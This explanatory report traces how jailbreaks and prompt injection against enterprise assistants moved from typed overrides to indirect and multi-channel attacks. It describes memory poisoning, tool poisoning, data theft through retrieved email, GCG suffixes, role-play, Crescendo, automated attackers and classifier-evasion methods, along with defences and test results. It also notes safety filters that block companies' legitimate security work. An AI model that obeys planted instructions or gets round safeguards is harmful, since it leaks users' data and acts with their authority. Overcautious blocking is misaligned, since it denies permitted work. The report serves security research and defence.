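# How jailbreak techniques have changed as AI is built into enterprise platforms, and what is expected next

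## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are, and what an enterprise assistant can do

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A business that builds a product on a model usually adds its own restrictions, such as limiting an insurer's chatbot to the topic of insurance. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model break a safety rule or restriction it would otherwise follow. In the best-known early jailbreaks, a person typed the input into a chat box, often asking the model to play a character exempt from the rules.

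Businesses have since connected models to company mail, files and software, so the models read a lot of text that their users never typed, some of it from strangers. Anyone who can get words into an employee's inbox can now try to steer the employee's assistant without having any access to it. A common claim is therefore that attacks are moving from direct (the user types the attack) to indirect (the model reads it somewhere) to multi-channel (the attack comes in by one route, such as an email, and spreads or leaves by another). Testing that claim requires clear definitions, because researchers and vendors disagree about what a jailbreak is.

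### Attackers, victims and rules

The attacker in a jailbreak is normally the user. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole test on an attacker who controls only the prompt and succeeds by getting content that the system would normally refuse to give. The attack breaks a rule set by whoever developed or deployed the model. The victim is often unclear, according to *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which contrasts jailbreaking with attacks in which outsiders plant security holes in the code that models write. A user who gets a crude joke out of a chatbot may embarrass the chatbot's maker, while one who gets usable advice on a crime may harm people who have never heard of the chatbot.

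In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override those of an application. The attacker is again the user, but the broken rule may have nothing to do with safety. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the examples of a user who extracts an application's confidential instructions, makes a support bot recommend a competitor, or gets a translation tool to write code. The harm falls on the business that runs the application, and it can be serious where the model controls other software. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns that a user may manipulate the model's tools and compromise the systems behind them.

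In indirect prompt injection, a third party places adversarial instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no account on the system, hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, because the model follows the hidden line instead of the recruiter's instruction to score the CV on its merits. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the older arrangement, in which the user was the attacker. It adds that the attack scales well, since a single poisoned page or document can compromise every user whose application fetches it.

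### A request for unread mail

An enterprise assistant is a model that an organisation connects to its mail, files, calendars or business software and that works with an employee's permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful example because Microsoft documents in some detail how it works. Suppose Dana, who works in purchasing at a fictional company, types "summarise my unread mail".

Those four words are a small part of what the model receives. The system instructions come before them and set out the assistant's job and its limits, as decided by the developer. The context window is everything the model has available when it produces its next output, from these instructions to the last retrieved document. Vendors publish rankings of how much authority each kind of text should have, and Damianakis and Psounis have combined several of them. The model developer's hard rules rank highest, followed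 by the platform's instructions and then those of the business that built the application. Dana's request ranks in the middle. Retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and the outputs of other programs have no authority, and the model should treat them as material to work on. The ranking describes how models should behave, and vendors differ on some details.

The assistant may also add things from memory. Microsoft lists three kinds for Copilot: saved memories, details that Copilot infers from past chats, and custom instructions. All of them sit in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. A saved memory stays until Dana deletes it, even if she deletes the chat it came from. Her company's administrators can switch memory off, but they cannot restrict what kind of information goes into it, and changes to it leave no entries in the audit log. (The feature was still in preview when Microsoft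 wrote this.)

So outside text can be present before the assistant opens any message. Microsoft's security team describes several ways an attacker can plant instructions in memory, a practice called memory poisoning. A link can open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. A document or email can carry hidden instructions, or the attacker can trick the user into pasting them.

The next step is retrieval, which fetches documents or messages into the context window. According to Microsoft's description of the architecture, Copilot sends a query to Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach an organisation's data, and adds the results to Dana's prompt before passing it to the model. In this example, the query returns eight messages: five from colleagues, a newsletter, a note from a supplier, and one from an address Dana has never seen. Retrieval can therefore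 bring in a large amount of text from outside the organisation. Microsoft says the assistant might draw on files, chats, meetings or the public web for other requests. Strangers can write in some of those places too.

Permissions apply during retrieval, so Copilot can read only what Dana has the right to open, and she can't use it to read the payroll folder. This permission check doesn't block the stranger's message, because Dana is allowed to read her own mail. Copilot can also still read everything else she can open, including contracts and price negotiations. Microsoft (2025) describes the possible damage from indirect injection as ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions that use the user's credentials.

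Suppose the supplier's note mentions a complaint that the company logs in a separate ticketing program. To read the complaint, the assistant needs a connector, which lets a model read from or act in another program. Microsoft offers two types. A synced connector copies the outside data into Microsoft Graph ahead of time. A federated connector, which Microsoft had released only as an early preview, leaves the data where it is and fetches it live through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* specifies that this live access uses the user's identity. With either type, text that a supplier writes in the ticket can enter Dana's context window. The connected program can also be hostile. Microsoft (2025) warns developers of "tool poisoning", in which a malicious server attacks the model through the tools it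 offers.

The model then writes its summary from one long stretch of text. David C explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within that text. The summary appears on Dana's screen, and the exchange goes into her chat history. Copilot can infer new memories from that history, so a sentence from the stranger's message could in principle remain in Copilot's memory after that morning.

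Many assistants do more than summarise. An agent is a model that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps. After each step, the software feeds the result back to the model as input for the next, and each result can bring in more outside text. If Dana's assistant passes the supplier's request for a meeting to a separate scheduling agent, the message may include the supplier's words. In Damianakis and Psounis's combined ranking, a message from such a subordinate agent has no more authority than a web page, even though it comes from inside the company's system.

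Not every instruction in Dana's inbox is an attack, since business mail consists largely of people asking for things. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe that includes an oven temperature. Nobody has authenticated the recipe's source, but the agent should obey the instruction because the user asked it to follow the recipe. A filter that looks only for commands inside documents cannot tell this case from an injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) likewise identifies the fault as acting on a command from an unauthorised source, and treats the prompt hidden in the data as only the means of causing it. If Dana has asked only for a summary, and a message requests the signed contract by Friday, the assistant should include the request in the summary but not act on it.

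*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) applies the idea of authority to individual decisions, and its definition of prompt injection can include planted content that gives no orders. Suppose Dana tells the assistant to pay the supplier whatever the purchase ledger shows, and the supplier's email states a higher figure. Dana gave the ledger, not the email, authority over the amount, so an assistant that pays the higher figure has fallen for an injection. If Dana had never named the ledger, the case would be much less clear. The paper leaves such cases out of its benchmark but acknowledges that they may still be prompt injection.

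### Which of these attacks are jailbreaks?

In one incident, an employee uses role-play to talk the company's personnel chatbot into giving legal advice, which its system instructions forbid. In another, the stranger's email in Dana's inbox gets her assistant to find a contract and send it to an outside address. Almost everyone in the field would recognise both as attacks, but they agree much less on what to call them.

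Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, later complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text, a test recorded in the web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He reserved "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters inside the model itself.

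Damianakis and Psounis draw much the same line and conclude that the two categories overlap without either containing the other. For example, a user who tricks a model with no system instructions into giving forbidden content has jailbroken it without using prompt injection. Other sources place one category inside the other. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. NIST classifies a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, although the same document later lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals.

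Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as the first two of seven stages in an attack, and name them with terms from conventional hacking. Injection is "initial access", which is complete once the hostile text reaches the context window. Jailbreaking is "privilege escalation", which overcomes the model's refusal to act on that text. Privilege here means the model's willingness to do something it was trained, or told in its system instructions, not to do. An attacker may not need the jailbreak if the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway.

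*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how an attack enters from what it achieves. The paper counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent, so an injection that merely redirects the assistant's authorised work does not qualify. The prohibited result can be a stored memory or a tool call as well as text.

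Practitioners tend to classify attacks by who is attacking. Microsoft announced its Prompt Shields filter in 2024 as protection against "direct (jailbreak) and indirect attacks". Its current documentation refers to user prompt attacks and document attacks, but the software still reports a user prompt attack in a field named "jailbreak". Usage varies even within Microsoft. A post on its Azure cloud service includes jailbreak attempts under direct injection, while its account of Copilot's defences uses "user prompt injection" and "cross-prompt injection" instead of "jailbreak".

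Applied to the two incidents, the definitions come out like this:

| Definition | Employee and personnel chatbot | Email and Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Damianakis and Psounis | Direct injection, no jailbreak | Indirect injection, no jailbreak |
| NIST | Jailbreak | Indirect injection |
| Brodt and colleagues | Injection followed by jailbreak | Injection; a jailbreak only if the model would otherwise refuse |
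| Mia and colleagues | Jailbreak, if the ban on legal advice is a safety policy | No jailbreak, unless an explicit safety policy forbade sending the contract |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | User prompt attack, reported as "jailbreak" | Document attack |

Under the entry for Mia and colleagues in the last column, if the same email were used to steal the same contract from two companies, only a company that had given its assistant a rule against sending contracts outside would have suffered a jailbreak. That is a sensible way to set the scope of a survey of how safety policies fail, but it would be a poor way to count thefts of company data.

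The choice of definition also affects the claim about direct and indirect attacks. If jailbreaks are defined as something the user types, they cannot become indirect, and at most some other attack could overtake them. The literature on change over time mostly avoids this problem by following both kinds of attack. Brodt and colleagues, for example, trace a single development from users typing crude override commands in 2022 to third parties planting text for assistants to find. This report follows both for the same reason, and uses "jailbreak" broadly to mean an input that makes a model break a safety rule or restriction, whoever wrote it and however it arrived.

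## Why access to company data and tools changes the attack

The concern about enterprise assistants is that an outsider who gets text into the model's input can act with an employee's authority. A model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Connecting it to a company's mail, files and software exposes it to outsiders' text and gives it private data and the power to act. These claims are not equally well supported, and it is possible to accept that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data but doubt that this gives outsiders an employee's authority.

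### One stream, and what the model makes of it

Current models receive everything in the context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers use role tags to label passages as coming from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model itself. These tags are part of the same sequence, and David C points out that all the model does with that sequence is predict the next token.

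In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure whether a model can tell instructions from data. They put the same short command first among the model's instructions and then inside the data, and compared the outputs. One test asks for the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, with a stray request to name a group of crows. When the request is in the data and the answer includes the word "murder", the model has followed a command it should have treated as data. The score is the share of commands that the model ignores when they appear in the data, counting only those it carries out when they appear among its instructions.

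Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on a test of how well they separate instructions from data, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Extra training raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then carried out only 50% of the commands they were supposed to obey, down from 68%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test. All nine models are now old. Zverev and colleagues accept that experiments of this kind can never prove separation impossible.

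In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of newer models as they read identical passages under different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only what the tag contributed. They then tagged user-style text as tool output. The classifiers still gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's, which means the style outweighed the tag. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered as least user-like and 70% when it registered as most user-like.

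Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist prompt injection mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where the text came from. They tested four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may differ. But the argument requires only that models sometimes misidentify the source, since even a model that is right nearly every time can be a poor defence when an outsider chooses the text.

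### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. A website that looks up orders might insert a visitor's input directly into a command written in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types SQL instead of an order number can then make the database run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. They write the command in advance with a placeholder for the input, and the database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it is SQL.

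David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous" because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries enforce SQL's distinction between commands and values, but a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which passages are data, is an attempt to add one. Blocking known attack phrases works even less well, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He warns of a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly.

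Brodt and colleagues argue that the comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage prompt injection can do. SQL injection usually stops at the database, whereas prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to use, and can arrive in an image or a sound recording as well as in text. They accept that both attacks have the same root cause, a failure to keep commands separate from data. The comparison is therefore fair about the cause but misleading about both the remedy and the potential damage.

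### Borrowed authority

David C prefers an older idea, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. In Dana's case, the deputy is her assistant. When the stranger's email gets it to fetch a contract, the company's access controls process the request as Dana's and correctly allow it, so the contract leaves the company without any permission check failing.

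*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' tools to one cause, which it calls "principal trust inversion" (a principal is a party on whose behalf a system acts). Chu classified the papers alone, so the claim that all these attacks share one cause deserves some caution. The survey also explains that filters built for chatbots work poorly on agents because harm can come from a combination of individually authorised actions, or from text that entered an agent's memory weeks earlier.

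Researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledge that agents which process emails, documents and code are open to indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It is less clear how many organisations use such agents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey in which 82% of US state and territorial technology chiefs reported that employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. That figure doesn't separate assistants with access to mail and files from chatbots with none.

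The outsider may get only the part of Dana's authority that looks routine, so the weakest point in the argument is its assumption that the outsider gets all of it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tried 20 attack scenarios, five of which never succeeded. Those five required destructive or high-privilege actions, such as deleting files or secretly copying an outsider into an email. The paper suggests that safety training suppresses such actions more reliably than it suppresses sending an ordinary message. But sending an ordinary message may be all a thief needs to do.

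### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the theft of data to three conditions. The assistant must read text that an attacker can influence, it must have access to private data, and it must have some way to send data out. The attack on Dana needs all three, so her company can stop it by removing any one:

- **Outside text.** If the assistant reads mail from colleagues only, the stranger's instructions never reach the model. Dana also loses summaries of her suppliers' mail, and a colleague can still forward something hostile.
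- **Private data.** If a separate assistant handles outside mail and can't open company files, the stranger may take control of it but will find no contract there.
- **A way out.** If the assistant can't send messages, load outside images or open web addresses, the stranger can distort Dana's summary but never receives the contract.

Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest part of an attack to remove, and vendors have mostly responded to reported attacks by blocking it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this purpose. OpenAI says planted instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in that mode.

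Routes for data to leave a system are easy to overlook, however. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, but the tool could also open links on pages it had already visited. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

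The three conditions cover only theft. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, or a supplier whose email changes the amount on a payment, needs neither private data nor a way to send it out. For such cases David C recommends a broader rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's email, Dana's assistant could then do only what the stranger could. This would stop the theft and the false payment, but it would also stop the assistant from checking a supplier's email against the contract, which is the sort of job Dana wants it for.

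### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks. An attacker who fails can send another email, so the useful figure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

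If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. The attempts can target different people, so one email to each of 500 employees counts as 500 attempts. This is why Willison remarked that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

But attempts are rarely independent. Some targets are soft and others nearly immune, so a failure is evidence that the next try at the same target will fail too. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out the consequences for jailbreaks. They let the success chance vary between targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The average chance of at least one success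 in N attempts is then

1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the share of targets still standing shrinks in proportion to N^−α, much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. The effect is large even when the average chance on a single attempt stays at 1%:

| How the 1% average is spread over targets | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
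|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half are immune | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| One in 100 always falls, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In real tests, too, attack success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to the many targets that any single attempt has only a tiny chance of breaking. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, which has since been superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

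An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) revised each attack up to 64 times in response to the agent. Against GPT-5.5, the original attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks, from which the formula predicts 27% after 64 attempts, but the revised attacks succeeded on 65%. Against Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73% and the revised attacks reached 31%, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction.

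If attackers make one attempt on each of 500 companies, with a 1% chance of success each time, they will breach five on average, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. But if the companies run the same model in the same way, breaches are more likely to come many at once, after long stretches with none.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that outsiders need not gain any authority even though models confuse instructions with data, because ordinary software around the model can enforce the system's limits. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reviews several such designs. One, CaMeL, derives the permitted steps and flow of data from the user's request alone and checks each tool call against them. It completed 77% of a standard set of office-style tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Another, FIDES, labels data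 by secrecy and trustworthiness and restricts where each kind may go.

Such controls, however strict, can't stop an attacker from misusing the permissions a model has. When Aljumaily and colleagues put a strict monitor around a small open model, the attacks that got through all falsified a report that the model had permission to write. Building the separation into the model would go further, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* still lists that as a research direction, and describes today's delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard boundary.

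A more optimistic view is that better models will resist these attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for its predecessor. He still considers prevention impossible in the general case, though experiments like those of Zverev and colleagues can't establish that. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks on its coding agent succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Even if the 720 attempts were statistically independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

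Cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.2% helps, because an attacker then needs 500 independent attempts instead of 100 for the same 63% chance of at least one success. But a model that resists attacks in one job may not resist them in another. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a desktop without safeguards, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

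An attack is worth attempting when the expected gain outweighs the effort and risk. Sending an email is easy, but finding wording that works takes effort, and failures can give the attacker away, so David C advises companies to watch for failed tool calls. Copying an existing attack takes less effort. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) followed players who attacked one another's defences, and found that 64% of those who reused an attack they had received repeated it character for character. The changes defenders made after a breach reduced the success of similar attacks. The effort and risk may help to explain why Willison could tell *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

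### What each position predicts

If outsiders can use an employee's access through the assistant, attacks on enterprise assistants should start mainly from text that outsiders can write, and the damage should depend more on what the assistant can reach than on how cleverly the attacker words the request. The same products should also be compromised repeatedly, because blocking one route for data to leave doesn't stop the assistant from confusing outsiders' text with the employee's instructions.

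If software around the model can contain the problem, it should keep working when attackers adapt, and the attacks that still succeed should be those that stay within the user's task, such as a false figure in a genuine report. If better models can solve the problem, the success rates of adaptive attackers should keep falling, in desktop and office work as well as in coding. If cost holds attackers back, real attacks should be rarer and cruder than laboratory results suggest, and many should be copies of earlier ones. Attacks should then become more common as companies give their assistants access to more that is worth stealing.

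## Laboratory work on direct jailbreaks, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have studied direct jailbreaks since 2022, so if better models can solve the problem, progress should appear there first. In a direct jailbreak, the attacker sees each answer and can try again. The same techniques also matter for indirect attacks, because an outsider who plants text in an email can use them whenever the model would otherwise refuse.

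### From override commands to computed suffixes

The crudest direct attack is an override, in which the user tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Overrides were common in 2022 and worked because early models had little training in whose instructions to follow when two conflicted. Developers then trained models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that model a score of 99.99% for resisting users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI now treats the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to perfect to show further progress.

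Role-play, in which the model answers as a character exempt from the rules, spread in late 2022. In their 2023 paper *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt traced such attacks to competing objectives in training, which rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. Role-play brings these objectives into conflict. Developers trained later models on prompts of this kind, and outside researchers proposed simple additions such as Self-Reminder, which reinforces the safety instructions. More recently, developers have trained models to reason before they answer, which OpenAI says makes them more resistant to jailbreaks. But attackers can also exploit the reasoning. Mia and colleagues list a 2026 attack, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, that weakens the refusal by leading the model through a long stretch of harmless reasoning.

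In 2023 a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) used computation instead of persuasion to jailbreak models. A program adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model tends to comply. It chooses the adjustments using the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output, so the attacker needs a model whose internals are open. The strings often look like gibberish, whereas safety training had concentrated on sentences that people might plausibly write. One string could work on many requests. Strings computed on open models sometimes worked on closed ones, so keeping a model's internals secret was not enough to protect it.

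Small changes can easily break a gibberish suffix, however. The SmoothLLM defence makes random changes to the input to see whether the attack survives, while Erase-and-Check repeatedly deletes parts of the input and checks what remains. Some attackers switched to programs that evolve readable prompts. Computed suffixes have since become much less effective. Mia and colleagues report that these suffixes can transfer poorly to closed or strongly trained models, and in their tests GCG failed on all 50 requests put to Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model.

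### Disguise and gradual persuasion

By 2024, researchers were hiding requests in unusual formats. ArtPrompt draws the sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and CodeAttack presents the request as code to complete. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already described the weakness behind such attacks, which is that a model learns to read far more formats in general training than its safety training covers. Bijection Learning (2025) teaches the model a private code during the conversation, but the teaching takes up a lot of the context window.

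Developers have largely closed this route on the strongest models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. A disguise may still get past a separate filter, though. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not.

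Gradual persuasion spreads a prohibited request over a conversation. In Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, the user starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's replies to move towards the prohibited subject. The method exploits how models interpret each request in light of the conversation so far, and it evades safety checks that look at one message at a time.

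Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, reviewed 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods and asked why they work. One possible explanation is that the length of a conversation alone weakens the effect of the model's safety training. To test this, they compared three ways of making the same request: asking once, asking repeatedly with small changes of wording, and leading up to it from safe topics over a conversation of similar length. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

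| Target model | Asked once | Asked repeatedly | Led up to gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added at most six percentage points, while the gradual approach added at least 39. A second experiment, on seven models, varied the questions that came before the harmful one. Steadily more harmful questions worked best, or tied for best, on every model. But two versions of the Vicuna model complied just as often after a series of mild questions, so the build-up doesn't always explain the success. All the models in these two experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but planned conversations may well still work better than merely long ones.

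Li and colleagues distinguish four ways of organising a multi-turn attack, which an attacker can combine: escalating the dialogue, refining the strategy after each failure, branching into parallel conversations, and splitting the task between sessions. The method determines how much defenders need to see. Escalation becomes obvious only over a whole conversation, and detecting branching requires comparing related conversations. In a split attack, the attacker submits harmless-looking pieces of a forbidden task in separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere, so no single session contains enough to reveal the aim. OpenAI says it improved its safeguards for Astra so that they handle context from several conversations better.

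### Models that attack other models

Attackers soon began using other models to write jailbreaks. PAIR (2023) refines a jailbreak over repeated attempts, and TAP (2024) explores many variations as a tree and prunes the weak branches. AutoDAN-Turbo (2025) also collects strategies and reuses them. All three methods use the target model's answers to judge whether an attempt came closer, so they can find whatever gap remains in safety training and don't depend on a particular one.

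Li and colleagues measured how much a smarter attacker gains by running three versions of one attack system with the same limit on turns. Against GPT-4o, a fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, a version that adjusted to feedback 64%, and a version with agents that planned and revised the attack 82%. Success rates against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest target, were lower but followed the same order, at 27%, 34% and 47%.

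Developers responded with classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Human attackers spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and fully succeeded only once. Then, in February 2026, AISI announced an automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that beat them using only feedback on whether each input was blocked. It also beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. This kind of search triggers many blocks, so a developer that monitors whole accounts is more likely to notice it than one that judges each message alone.

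Developers also run their own automated attackers, and OpenAI trains its models against one called GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training, so familiarity with GPT-Red can't fully explain Astra's high scores. OpenAI also ran the tests in the system card without the classifiers that protect the public product.

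### Attacks and defences by part of the agent

Most of this work treats the model as a chatbot. Mia and colleagues examined how jailbreaks apply to agents. They searched the literature from 2022 to August 2026 and kept 116 of the 271 attacks and 63 of the 88 defences they screened.

The paper separates attackers who see only a system's inputs and outputs from those who can read the model's internals. It sorts the first kind of attack by the part of the agent it targets. It sorts the second kind by method: following gradients, searching through candidate prompts, or altering the internal signals behind a refusal. Its categories of defence follow the structure of an agent in much the same way, so the two lists can be set side by side:

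| Part of the agent | Example of an attack | Example of a defence | Limit of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the user | PAIR refines a prompt over repeated attempts | Llama Guard classifies the reply before release | Cannot undo an earlier plan, stored memory or tool call |
| Planning and reasoning | TRACE breaks a harmful task into parts | AgentSpec applies written rules at set checkpoints | Can miss harm that emerges only over several steps |
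| Tools | STAC links tool calls into a harmful sequence | Progent restricts which tools and inputs the agent may use | Does not cover tools that bypass its checks |
| Memory | MINJA plants hostile text in memory through ordinary queries | A-MemGuard compares memories to find anomalies | Needs other memories that it can rely on |
| Communication with other agents | Agent Smith spreads a jailbreak from agent to agent | TrinityGuard monitors agents and raises alerts | Mainly diagnoses problems and does not repair them |

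The paper describes the evidence on memory as limited. Several of the attacks on groups of agents also assume a particular arrangement, such as agents interacting in random pairs.

MINJA shows that a single attack can have a direct stage and an indirect one. The attacker types queries, as in any direct jailbreak, but the harm comes later, when the agent retrieves what it stored in its memory. If several employees share that memory, the person harmed may be a colleague who typed nothing unusual.

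### How much effort a direct jailbreak takes now

A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system whose safeguards it had tested. In tests on two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

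Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-protected topics. Some companies add monitoring models that cover only particular topics, and a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Outside biology, AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work developers put into their defences.

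Developers have since put a lot of that work into cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. SecurityBrief UK reports that the filters on the earlier Fable 5 were designed to block penetration testing and exploit development as well as ransomware, so they could also block the work of a company's own security staff.

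Experts have continued to jailbreak new models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's testers found a jailbreak that drew prohibited content from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive grey-box access, which gave them partial knowledge of the system that an ordinary attacker lacks, and OpenAI fixed the specific attacks they reported. On this evidence, jailbreaking a well-defended model on a well-defended topic is too hard for most casual users but can take a specialist less than a day.

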